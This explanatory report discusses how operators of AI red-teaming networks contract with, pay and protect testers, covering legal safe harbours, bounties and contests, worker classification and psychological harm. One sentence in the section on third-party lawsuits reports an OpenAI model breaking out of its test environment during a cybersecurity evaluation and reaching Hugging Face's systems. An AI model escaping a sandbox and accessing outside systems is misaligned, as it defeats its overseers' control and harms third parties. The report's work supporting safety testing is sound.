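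Without waiting for legislation, an operator can promise participants by contract the protections SB 53 gives covered employees and let them use the same anonymous reporting channel. It can also adopt the Directive's deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to say what action will follow. A false alarm from an outsider who sees only part of a safety system should do little damage if the clause requires a reasonable belief and allows reports only to public authorities. The participant can also describe the danger without revealing the attack. If an intermediary runs the network, the developer must make the same promise, because the secrets at stake belong to the developer.

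### Why testers need a safe harbour

Red-teamers do things that the terms of service for AI models usually forbid. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, explain how this can create legal trouble in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation, and a developer could argue that a jailbreak does this. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits for circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. How these laws apply to attacks on AI models is unsettled, but OpenAI has already tried a version of the hacking argument. It asked a court to dismiss a New York Times copyright lawsuit partly because of how the newspaper had tested its model.

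Account suspensions are a more immediate risk. Longpre and colleagues know of researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. One artist who investigated whether Midjourney copied existing images was suspended repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Lost subscriptions can cost hundreds of dollars. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who did the research anyway, so it can't show how many others were put off.

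The proposal concerns independent researchers, whereas participants in a paid network have permission to test. That permission covers only a particular model, period and set of methods. Participants can exceed it by retrying a prompt from a personal account, continuing to test for a day after the campaign closes, or checking whether the same attack works on a rival's model. The company's automated enforcement system may also have no record of their permission.

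Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments for companies. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, give up claims under copyright law, and waive any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

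Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer an open appeals process and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to limit research just because the results might be against its interests. Researchers need this commitment as well as protection from lawsuits, which are rare but ruinous, because a company can easily ban an account, and a ban can end a project overnight.

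In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid disrupting services or violating anyone's privacy. A researcher who came across someone else's data would have to stop, report it and delete every copy.

One objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so someone who sold a jailbreak would not qualify. That works for lawsuits, where there is time to examine the evidence, but it is harder to apply to account suspensions, because a company that sees someone extracting instructions for a weapon has to decide within minutes whether to cut them off. The operator of a paid network can make this decision more easily because it knows who its participants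 are and can give them separate accounts for each campaign. If it still suspends someone by mistake, it should pay them for the lost time.

Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the company should not decide whether a red-teamer acted in good faith "at the sole discretion" of its own staff. Microsoft's 2026 bounty terms still reserve that decision to Microsoft. An operator could instead name an outside lawyer or arbitrator in the contract, at modest cost, because disputes should be uncommon.

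### HackerOne's framework and its adopters

Companies were slow to accept the 2024 proposal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that several companies would not change their policies until the government made them. OpenAI did extend its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer offering comprehensive protection.

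HackerOne (2026) launched a standard text called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, agrees not to take legal action, and grants limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also promises to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. The protection applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls, so an intermediary can't use it to protect people who test a client's model unless the client adopts it too.

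HackerOne's guidance also says that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and may not withdraw the protection retroactively. But companies must opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default in new programmes.

Neither the launch announcement nor the guidance names any organisation that has adopted the framework. The announcement lists Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and the US Department of Defense among organisations that trust HackerOne, but they appear there as customers and may not have accepted the new terms. Participants can check whether a programme has adopted the framework by looking for a badge on its HackerOne page. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over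 their own research programmes. Neither company answered CyberScoop's request for comment.

### What a safe harbour cannot promise

A company can give up its own right to sue, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. The policy also doesn't bind other countries, and a later administration could withdraw it. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to create or possess even if the company's contract permits it.

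Payment may add to participants' legal risk. Longpre and colleagues note that wilfully breaking copyright law's rules on circumvention for private financial gain can be a crime. A developer's clear authorisation should greatly reduce this risk for paid participants, but only while they stay within its terms. The contract should therefore define the scope of authorised testing precisely and name someone who can quickly approve, in writing, any test that might fall outside it.

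Third parties can also sue. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an outside participant had been running that test, a promise from OpenAI not to sue would not have bound Hugging Face. Microsoft's bounty terms include a warning about this risk and a useful protection for researchers. Before Microsoft shares the content of a report with an affected company, it gets that company's written commitment not to pursue the researcher. It reveals the researcher's identity only with the researcher's written permission.

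Microsoft will also confirm that a researcher followed its rules, but it will not defend or compensate a researcher who is sued by a third party. This is understandable for bounty hunters, but an operator that tells participants what to attack should pay for the legal defence of anyone who stayed within its instructions. Otherwise, a participant could follow every rule, win the case and still owe more in legal fees than they earn from the network in a year.

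Participants may also have claims against the operator. Microsoft limits its liability under the bounty programme to $100, as far as local law allows, and requires most disputes with people in the United States to go to individual arbitration or a small claims court within a year. A red-teamer who developed trauma symptoms could spend $100 on a single therapy session, and might not connect the symptoms with the work until the year had passed. A fair contract would exclude injuries from the cap and start the time limit when the person learns the cause of the harm.

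### Ownership and reuse of prompts

An operator needs enough rights in a participant's prompts to reproduce a fault, fix it and check later versions of the model, but it may want much broader rights. Under Microsoft's bounty terms, researchers keep ownership of their submissions but grant Microsoft a permanent, irrevocable and royalty-free licence. Microsoft may modify a submission, build other work on it, commercialise it, use it to promote its programmes and pass these rights on to others. It guarantees neither payment nor credit, and a researcher who later leaves the programme can't withdraw the licence.

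The licence is non-exclusive, so researchers can still use their own work, subject to the confidentiality rules. This is better than a full transfer of ownership, which could prevent a participant from using their own technique for another client. Red-teamers depend on methods they have developed over years, and paying for ten hours of testing does not give an operator ownership of those methods. The contract should state that the operator may use prompts written for a campaign, but that general methods remain the participant's.

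The operator's consent form should have a separate box for each later use of a participant's prompts, because each use affects the participant in a different way. Most participants would expect a company to rerun their prompts to check that a fault stays fixed. They may feel differently about training an automated attacker on their work, since it could eventually take over part of their job. An intermediary might also want to sell a collection of successful prompts to several developers.

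The operator should get participants' consent before training on their prompts, because it is very hard to remove one person's prompts from a trained model. Participants should be able to withdraw consent until a stated date, and the operator should tell them when their material enters a training set. Prompts that draw on a participant's own life need particular care. A person who tests for prejudice, for example, may use insults they have received or details of their family and faith. The operator can often keep the structure of such an attack and replace the personal details before reusing it. Participants should also be able to choose, for each finding, whether a publication credits them by name.

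## Paying participants

The contract also sets how the operator pays participants. The four main options are an hourly fee, a fixed fee for a whole campaign, a bounty for each finding the operator accepts, and prizes for the best performers in a contest. A skilled red-teamer may attack a well-defended model for days and find nothing, so the choice largely determines whether they are paid for that time.

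| Method | Who bears the cost of finding nothing | What it rewards | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly fee | Operator | Time spent, including slow work | Can include failed attacks |
| Fixed fee | Operator, though participants bear the cost of overruns | Finishing quickly | Planned coverage, sometimes shallow |
| Bounty | Participant | Severe faults that are easy to prove | Detailed successes, few failures |
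| Contest prize | Everyone who doesn't win | Whatever earns points | Many attempts, concentrated where the points are |

### How payment shapes the evidence

A developer that wants to say its model resists requests for help with poisons needs to know how hard people tried to get that help. A participant paid by the hour can report that she spent eight hours on thirty approaches and that none worked. A bounty hunter has no reason to write such a report, because nobody will pay for it. If nobody claims a bounty, the developer can't tell whether the model is robust or the hunters were working on something else.

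The size of a bounty affects which problems red-teamers work on. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, OpenAI's base payment for a critical security flaw in a core product is up to $30,000, or $100,000 for an exceptional one, and the total can reach $172,000 only with bonuses. *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* (Quinn) reports that a separate bounty for safety problems, such as an agent that takes harmful actions at scale, pays at most $7,500. OpenAI pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in its biology programme, double the earlier reward. A company has to compete with criminals who also buy software exploits, so the gaps don't prove that OpenAI cares less about harmful behaviour. But they give someone who can do both kinds of work a strong reason to choose software.

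Bounties also discourage people from confirming each other's findings. Microsoft pays the first person to submit an eligible report of a flaw, and may pay later reporters only if they add new information. Two people who find the same fault independently provide better evidence than one, yet the second usually earns nothing. Paying per report can also attract too many reports. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated submissions (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). OpenAI's security bounty now multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report, which gives hunters a reason to send fewer and better ones.

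A contest platform can record failed attacks as well as successful ones. In its first contest, Gray Swan (2024) counted 100,000 attempts and 10,000 submitted jailbreaks against 25 models. However, entrants try the kinds of attack that the rules reward. At DEF CON in 2025, Gray Swan offered one of its four $250 prizes for the successful attack that used the least text, but the shortest attack may not expose the most dangerous fault.

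For a standing network, the best arrangement is usually an hourly or fixed fee with a modest bonus for severe findings. The fee pays participants for thorough work on models that may turn out to be safe, and the bonus gives them a reason to keep looking.

### Hourly rates

Most published hourly rates come from job advertisements, which show what companies offer, not what people earn. Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers, offers $70 to $84 an hour in its *AI Safety Red Teamer* listing to people with a degree and at least five years' professional experience. Its *LLM Red Team Specialist* listing offers $60 to $90 an hour to people in the United States who can find weaknesses in AI agents. Trajectory Labs sought a contractor to test unreleased products full-time for two months at $50 to $80 an hour.

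Rates for similar work can differ by more than a factor of two. Mercor offers $48 to $62 an hour in its *information technology (IT) analyst* (2026) listing, for red-teamers who speak English and Swedish, and $20 to $22 in its *AI Safety Expert* listing, for those who speak English and Telugu, a language of southern India. The duties are nearly identical, and both jobs require previous red-teaming experience. Job sites listed both for Toronto, although the work is remote.

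The two projects may have had different clients, and Mercor may have found it harder to recruit Swedish speakers. That would explain why it could pay Telugu speakers less, but the difference is still unfair because both groups do the same job and may read the same kinds of abuse. An operator might defend adjusting pay for local living costs, but setting pay by language doesn't do that, since some Telugu speakers live in expensive cities such as Toronto. Low rates may also drive skilled testers away from languages that red-teaming already neglects, leaving people who use models in those languages with less protection.

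### What contests pay

The 631 participants in Gray Swan's first contest shared $40,000, a mean of about $63. Its October 2026 contest had $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to Kahn. With the same number of participants, the mean would be about $475, but a bigger prize fund may attract more people and persuade them to work longer. Hourly pay can't be calculated from either mean without knowing how long participants worked.

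The same problem affects the best-known individual case. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* profiles Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at a gaming company, who made $10,000 from more than 1,000 Gray Swan challenges in almost a year. That is less than $10 per challenge, which works out to just under $20 an hour if each took half an hour, or less than $5 an hour if each took two hours. He may also have earned more than most participants, since magazines tend to profile successful people.

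Mean hourly pay can be much higher than what most participants earn. Suppose 100 people each spend 20 hours on a contest with $30,000 in prizes. Their mean pay is $15 an hour. If ten winners take 70% of the money, they average $2,100 each, or $105 an hour. The other 90 share the remaining $9,000, which averages $100 each, or $5 an hour, and many of them would probably receive nothing.

Even participants who earned the average might have to wait for their money. Under its 2025 DEF CON rules, Gray Swan pays people only when their total winnings exceed $100, and carries smaller sums over to future contests. The threshold reduces administrative work, but someone who wins $80 and then quits may never receive the money. An operator could avoid this by paying any balance on request.

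At $50 an hour, the same $30,000 would buy 600 hours of work. The contest produces 2,000 hours, though a beginner's hour may be worth less than a specialist's.

### The case for contests

Contests have advantages for participants. Entry is open, and skill matters more than credentials. Entrants know the prizes in advance and may leave at any time. Many enter for fun or to learn. Bettridge began because he found it funny to watch models fail, and it would be odd to say a company exploits a well-paid engineer who spends an evening that way.

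This defence works well for an occasional contest, but less well when an operator relies repeatedly on the same people's unpaid effort. Gray Swan also runs the Proving Ground, which releases four new challenges every week. The rewards it lists are points, rankings, participation streaks and a public profile, which it promotes as preparation for cash contests and paid jobs. Beginners may get good training from it, but Gray Swan also tells them they are helping to stress-test frontier models. If Gray Swan or a client uses the results to improve a product, the training is also unpaid testing. Streaks encourage people to come back every week, which makes their participation a little less voluntary. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the community would be shrinking if the company had not worked hard to keep it engaged.

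A person can freely enter each contest and still do badly overall. In the invented contest, an entrant with a one-in-ten chance of winning would have a 59% chance of winning none of five such contests. The five contests would take 100 hours and pay that person $500 on average. Skilled people tend to win repeatedly, so a weaker entrant's chances may be much worse than one in ten. Operators could help people judge their chances by publishing the median payment, the median hours and the share of entrants who received nothing.

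Operators could also guarantee a minimum hourly rate. In the example, $10 an hour for everyone would cost $20,000 and leave $10,000 in prizes for the ten winners, who would still average $60 an hour. An operator can't promise this to an unlimited number of entrants, some of whom would log hours without trying, but it could promise it to a limited group of regulars who document their attempts. If an operator plans its testing around certain people taking part, it should pay them for their time.

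### What fair pay includes

A participant on a good hourly rate can still spend a lot of unpaid time on a campaign. Suppose she earns $70 an hour for ten hours of testing. She also spends two unpaid hours reading instructions, three writing up findings, one in a debriefing and one recovering from disturbing material. She has earned $700 for 17 hours, or about $41 an hour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union Communications Workers of America, lists unpaid training and waiting for work among the problems of data workers in the United States. An operator should pay for all the time a campaign requires, including recovery.

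Members of a standing network also have to wait for work. Mercor's *Data Analysis Expert* listing is an application to join a pool, and Mercor warns that an invitation may come within a week or take several months. An operator should pay a retainer if it asks someone to keep a particular week free, but it doesn't owe wages to everyone on its list. Mercor's terms allow it to shorten projects or end them early. If a two-month project ends after a week, the operator should pay a cancellation fee to anyone who turned down other work for it.

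Participants should receive full pay for a careful report even when they find nothing. The report should list the attacks they tried, the model version and the time they spent, so that a colleague can repeat a sample of the attacks. If the company paid less for finding nothing, participants would have a reason to present trivial faults as findings.

Paying people promptly across borders can be difficult. Mercor pays weekly through the payment services Stripe or Wise, and Gray Swan offers to help winners in countries where Stripe is unavailable. Microsoft's bounty terms require a US tax form within 30 days, and a researcher who misses the deadline may not be paid. Microsoft also pays the bounties of public-sector employees, including those in education, to their employers rather than to them. Before work starts, an operator should explain any forms, fees or restrictions and confirm that it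 can lawfully pay each participant.

A company may raise its rates after someone has submitted a finding. When OpenAI increased its security bounties in November 2026, it applied the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for. It also paid the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. Any cut-off would exclude some earlier recipients, and OpenAI's was more generous than it had to be.

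Finally, participants need an independent review when an operator rejects a claim. Microsoft lets participants request one re-review within 30 days, but its own security response centre makes the final decision. Gray Swan's DEF CON contest used software to grade submissions, then let entrants appeal to a group of Gray Swan staff and outside security experts. Including outsiders is an improvement if they can overrule the staff. The reviewer should also check whether the developer fixed the fault after rejecting the claim. If the operator says someone else reported the fault first, it should show the reviewer a dated record of the earlier report.

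### Whether hazard pay is fair

Cohere, which develops language models, advertised a US$40-an-hour contract role that sometimes involves deliberate exposure to sexual, violent or psychologically disturbing content. Applicants can't tell from a single rate how much of the money, if any, is for the exposure. An operator could instead pay an ordinary rate and add a stated premium for hazardous sessions.

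The argument for paying a premium for disturbing work is that participants take a risk mainly for other people's benefit. A premium also gives the operator more financial reason to reduce participants' exposure. The objection is that extra money has the strongest effect on people who need it most, and may persuade someone to ignore a history of trauma.

The disagreement is about whether participants can judge the risk. Many people take dangerous jobs for higher pay, which is usually acceptable if they understand the danger and have other options. Red-teamers have less information about the risks of their work, because researchers have hardly studied the long-term effects. But withholding the extra pay wouldn't protect people who need the money, because they would probably take the job anyway and earn less.

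It is better to pay the premium and limit its influence on people's decisions. The operator should first reduce the hazard and set a maximum exposure that no payment can raise. It should pay the premium by the session, since paying for each disturbing item would reward people for viewing more. Participants who stop early should keep the whole premium. In its *AI Safety Experts* listing, Mercor makes projects with more sensitive material optional and promises to tell people the topics beforehand. That choice means much more if those who decline can get other work at the ordinary rate.

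The premium can't replace care. An extra 25% on Cohere's rate would add $50 to a five-hour session, which would not pay for much treatment. Contests are particularly unsuitable for distressing subjects, because participants who lose are exposed to the material and paid nothing.

### Employees or contractors

Operators usually hire outside testers as independent contractors, who may not receive a minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks. Data workers, who write, label or rate material used to train AI, have challenged this classification in several American lawsuits. Some of their work overlaps with red-teaming, and the same legal tests could apply to paid networks.

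The most advanced case is a lawsuit that Steve McKinney, a former worker, filed against the data company Scale AI in California in December 2024. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an account by a law firm that represents workers, McKinney alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and cut their pay when tasks exceeded its time estimates. Cutting pay this way turns an hourly fee into a fixed one and makes workers bear the cost of the company's bad estimates. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Scale's Outlier platform and its competitors, also reports reduced pay for overtime.

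Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether the workers were employees.

California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, known as the ABC test:

- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both in the contract and in practice;
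- **B:** the work is outside the company's usual business;
- **C:** the worker has an established independent business in the same kind of work.

An intermediary that sells red-teaming would have great difficulty satisfying B, because its participants do the work it sells. A developer could argue that its business is building models, but testing them is arguably part of that. A security consultant with several clients would probably satisfy C, while a student who tests for one network would not. Detailed instructions and monitored sessions make A harder to prove. Contest entrants are a less obvious case because nobody hires them to complete a task.

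Other cases may settle more of the law. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) describes a similar Californian claim against Surge AI, another data company. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports a claim that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. Mercor asked a federal judge in Texas to send a proposed class action to arbitration, according to *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026). Workers with small claims may not be able to afford to pursue them unless they can sue together. Regulators may not step in either, since the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale, according to Gazetteer SF.

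Some participants would rather remain contractors, especially those who test for several companies for a few hours a year. Operators can still guarantee them a minimum rate, paid breaks and expenses by contract. Close supervision and compulsory breaks may make a contractor look like an employee legally. If an operator can't protect people from a hazard without supervising them this closely, it should employ them.

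### Paying again for reused attacks

An operator may rerun a participant's attacks for years, train an automated attacker on them or sell them to several developers. A licence like Microsoft's does not guarantee the participant any further payment for these uses.

There are reasonable objections to paying participants each time their work is used. Most people are paid once for their work, even if their employer profits from it for years. Developers may also fix a fault quickly, after which the attack loses much of its value. And it is very hard to measure how much one prompt contributed to a trained model.

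Operators can set a different price for each use of an attack. The original fee can cover reproducing a fault and checking that a fix still works, because participants expect those uses. Operators should make a separate one-off payment, agreed in advance, for using attacks to train an automated attacker. Resale is easier to price because it brings in identifiable income. If five developers each pay an intermediary $20,000 for the same 1,000 attacks, and the intermediary gives contributors 10% of the $100,000, contributors would receive $10 per attack.

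That sum is small, but Gray Swan's first contest paid an average of only $4 for each submitted jailbreak. Contest entrants whose submissions won nothing have the best claim to payment for reuse, because an operator that later uses one of their attacks commercially can hardly argue that the attack was worthless.

### Scarce skills and bargaining power

Kahn reported that the move from chatbots to agents has shrunk the pool of capable testers. This scarcity should help those who remain negotiate higher fees and better terms. OpenAI's larger bounties fit this pattern. For all but the least serious security flaws, the midpoints of its reward ranges more than quadrupled on average. But OpenAI may have raised them for other reasons, such as wanting faster reports or finding that the remaining flaws take longer to discover.

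The benefit will not reach everyone. A specialist in attacks on agents can ask for $90 an hour, while a Telugu speaker with red-teaming experience is offered $22. Even specialists have few potential customers, since only a handful of companies develop frontier models and one intermediary may serve several of them. Newcomers can also learn the work. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, and Gray Swan's beginners' challenges will help train competitors for the same jobs.

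Participants can't use their bargaining power well if they don't know what others earn, so operators should publish their pay ranges by type of work, language and country. This would also let outsiders see whether an operator pays less for some languages than for others.

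## Protecting participants from psychological harm

Red-teaming can harm participants psychologically even when it pays well. A participant may spend an hour posing as a racist until a model produces racist replies, then have to read those replies closely enough to grade them. Because there is so little research on red-teamers, operators have to choose safeguards with limited evidence.

### How the work can cause harm

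The best-documented hazard, familiar from content moderation, is repeated exposure to disturbing material. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, includes repeated exposure to traumatic material at work in its criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Unlike moderators, who view material that other people have made, red-teamers have to create it.

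Red-teaming often means playing a role. A red-teamer may adopt the persona of a sex trafficker or a terrorist, invent a plan such a person might follow, and judge how far the model helped. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, interviewed people who moderate, label or red-team content. One interviewee had studied white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, compare this kind of work to acting. Some actors have had nightmares about their characters' traumas or mistaken a character's thoughts for their own.

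Red-teamers may also suffer moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent acts that violate one's moral beliefs. To support the idea that people could feel guilty about what they say to a chatbot, Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment by Slater and colleagues, who repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study in virtual reality. Participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she got a memory question wrong. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. The reaction was weaker, though still measurable, when she communicated only by text. The experiment suggests that people can find pretend cruelty stressful while they are doing it, but not that it causes lasting injury. Pendse and colleagues also cite slaughterhouse workers and soldiers who have killed, but those comparisons are weaker because the killing was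 real.

Red-teaming may be easier than content moderation in that a generated picture usually has no real victim, whereas a moderator may have to watch a video of an actual murder. This is little comfort to red-teamers who have to elicit abuse of a group they belong to, because they are among its targets.

### Red-teamers who attacked stereotypes about themselves

Sieun Kim and colleagues measured the effects of such work in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 people who had studied at South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, which many Koreans regard as inferior. They screened applicants for symptoms of trauma, excluded seven, and paid each participant $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes. For 45 minutes, participants tried to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini produce prejudiced statements about people like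 them. They completed psychological scales just before and after this task.

| Scale | Average change, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at that moment | +1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | +1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of being stereotyped | +0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for one's own group | −0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | 0.24 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | 0.71 |

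The middle column divides the average change by the standard deviation of the participants' individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, a figure of 1.08 would mean about six in seven people felt more distressed after the task than before it. The last column gives the probability of a change at least this large if the task had no effect. With six scales, one result just under 0.05 could easily be due to chance, so the fall in esteem for the group is the least certain of the four changes. The other three would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

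Five of the 20 participants reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and exhaustion. Several participants took the model's insults as evidence of what Koreans privately think, reasoning that a model learns from many people's writing. One man whose attacks never worked was still ashamed of having tried to get ChatGPT to call him inferior, although other participants found the model's refusals comforting.

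Most participants also described the experience positively and were willing to do it again, and 14 thought 45 minutes was too short. Their experiences of discrimination helped them write attacks. A private tutor, for instance, based one on how he imagined wealthy parents talk about tutors from regional universities. Participants said they had become more critical of AI and felt they were protecting others like them. One was hurt and saddened by the replies but proud that her attack had worked.

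Kim and colleagues had no control group, so reading any offensive material might have caused the same distress. They did not follow up with participants, so nobody knows how long the distress lasted. Participants completed the second set of scales before a guided meditation and a debriefing, so the scores don't reflect any effect of either. The researchers also excluded people with certain trauma symptoms, so an operator that screens nobody might see worse reactions.

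### Evidence from regular workers

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 content workers in the summer of 2023. People who spent more hours a week with the material tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did people who worked with it for longer at a stretch (0.43). Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation in sleep quality. Average sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. The survey can't show that exposure caused the poor sleep. Only 9 of the 67 were red-teamers, and they typically spent 15 hours a week with the material, while most respondents spent 30 to 40.

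In the interviews, Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. If this is common, operators are most likely to reinvite the people who are most at risk. But when 14 workers reviewed the findings in later workshops, moral injury was among the problems they agreed with least. Only one of them identified as an AI tester, so the workshops are weak evidence about red-teamers.

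The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The company consulted experts in online safety before asking crowdworkers to attack its language models, and it measured the workers' well-being. In general, the workers enjoyed the task and felt motivated by the aim of making AI less harmful. However, they were reporting to the company that paid them, and the models they attacked produced only text. Their experience shows that red-teaming need not be miserable, but an operator can't use it to predict how people will react to realistic video or a voice that threatens them.

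Conditions were worse for many of the practitioners in China interviewed for *Organization Matters*. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support, so they relied on colleagues or endured the work in silence. One felt guilty about adding to colleagues' distress.

### What surveys of moderators add

Researchers have surveyed content moderators more than red-teamers, but people often misquote the results. Pendse and colleagues write that 93.1% of the 188 moderators surveyed by Ruth Spence and colleagues had moderate to severe distress. The original figure was 34.6%, or about 65 people instead of 175. That is still a serious problem, and critics who repeat the wrong number give companies an easy reason to dismiss it.

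A later survey of 160 moderators at an international company found moderate to severe distress in just over a quarter, according to Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025). Spence and DeMarco, who ran the survey, report that it mostly replicated the earlier results. Both surveys questioned current moderators, so they may have missed people who had quit because of distress. They might also have attracted people who were struggling and wanted to say so.

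In the first survey, moderators who saw distressing material more frequently were more distressed, which supports limits on exposure. The evidence on professional help is mixed. *Content moderator coping strategies* links support from colleagues to lower distress but finds no such link for well-being services, while Middlesex University says that a dedicated service made a real difference to the moderators in the later survey. The services may have differed in quality. Distressed people are also more likely to seek help, which can hide a service's benefits. Surveys are also difficult to compare because researchers do not agree on what to measure, as *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) notes.

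### Where the safeguards come from

Most advice on protecting red-teamers comes from other occupations. Pendse and colleagues borrowed their proposals from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators, and did not test them on red-teamers. Kim and colleagues used several safeguards with red-teamers but did not test them separately.

| Safeguard | Main source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
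| Specific warnings, trauma screening and freedom to stop | Research with human subjects | Used together by Kim and colleagues, with no separate tests |
| Exposure limits | Journalists and moderators | More exposure goes with more distress and worse sleep, but no study has established a safe limit |
| Muted, slowed or smaller media | Moderators | Content workers rate some of these tools highly |
| Varied assignments | Therapists and social workers | Untested on red-teamers |
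| Stepping out of role | Actors | Untested on red-teamers |
| Talking to colleagues | Moderators and actors | Linked to lower distress among moderators |
| Professional care | Moderators | Surveys disagree |

An operator should reduce red-teamers' exposure to disturbing material before trying to make them better at tolerating it, because coping techniques borrowed from other fields can fail. One guide for journalists suggests imagining bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen, and Pendse and colleagues recommend the idea to red-teamers. McDonough, Lewitzka and Bridgland tested it for content moderation in *No evidence of protection* and found that it did not reduce psychological harm. In another study, moderators' burnout did not change after a three-month resilience programme, and their resilience fell slightly.

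### Before the work

The consent notice for a campaign should already name the worst material. A warning should also say what the participant will do, for example: "You will write as a recruiter for a violent extremist group and grade about 60 replies, some of which may praise real attacks." Content workers told Zhang and colleagues that they wanted warnings to cover the tasks and their possible effects as well as the content. One had expected "a really easy job". Kim and colleagues also recommend teaching people beforehand how models come to produce prejudiced output, so that they are less likely to take an insult as society's judgment of them.

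Testers should be able to decline whole topics as well as single tasks. A new parent may be willing to test for racism but not for violence against children, and may feel differently a year later. The operator needs to recruit enough people to cover for those who decline, because the only available tester will find it hard to say no. It should also keep each tester's list of excluded topics from the staff who decide on future invitations, since they might infer something about the tester's history from it.

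**Screening is harder to do fairly.** Kim and colleagues excluded anyone who reported symptoms such as disturbed sleep, emotional numbness or constant alertness to danger. This was reasonable for a single experiment, where exclusion meant losing the chance to earn $38. An operator that applied the same rule to a network could deny someone a regular income because they sleep badly. The rule would also tend to exclude survivors of abuse and discrimination, who may be the best at recognising both in a model's answers. Rejecting people because of their mental health could also be illegal in many countries.

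Managers can also discriminate without a questionnaire. One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* described a team that tested for AI-generated pornography. Most of its members were men at first. Some found the work upsetting and left or moved to other tasks, and a manager said it could harm men's health. The company protected the men by replacing them with women, whom it exposed to the same work because managers considered them more stable and less likely to quit.

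A fairer system would let participants complete a questionnaire privately and discuss the result with an independent clinician. The operator would not see the answers or the score. The clinician could advise someone to avoid certain material, and the participant would decide what to tell the operator. Kim and colleagues would go further and screen out people at significant risk, even if they are eager to take part. For the most severe material, an operator could let the clinician veto an assignment when a participant is in immediate danger, for example after a recent suicide attempt. The participant should then get other work at the same ordinary rate.

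### During the work

Suppose a participant agrees to 20 hours of testing with severe material, and the operator caps exposure at two hours a day. The work will take two working weeks. If the developer wants the results in one week, the operator needs a second participant, because doubling the daily hours would defeat the purpose of the cap.

Grading and writing up findings also count as exposure, since participants have to reread the material. If every two hours of attacks require another hour of grading, the 20 hours become 30 and the schedule grows to 15 working days. The operator also needs spare days in the schedule. A participant who stops after four two-hour days has done 8 of the original 20 hours, leaving a replacement with at least six days of work. If the launch date is fixed and there are no spare days, managers will be tempted to talk people out of stopping.

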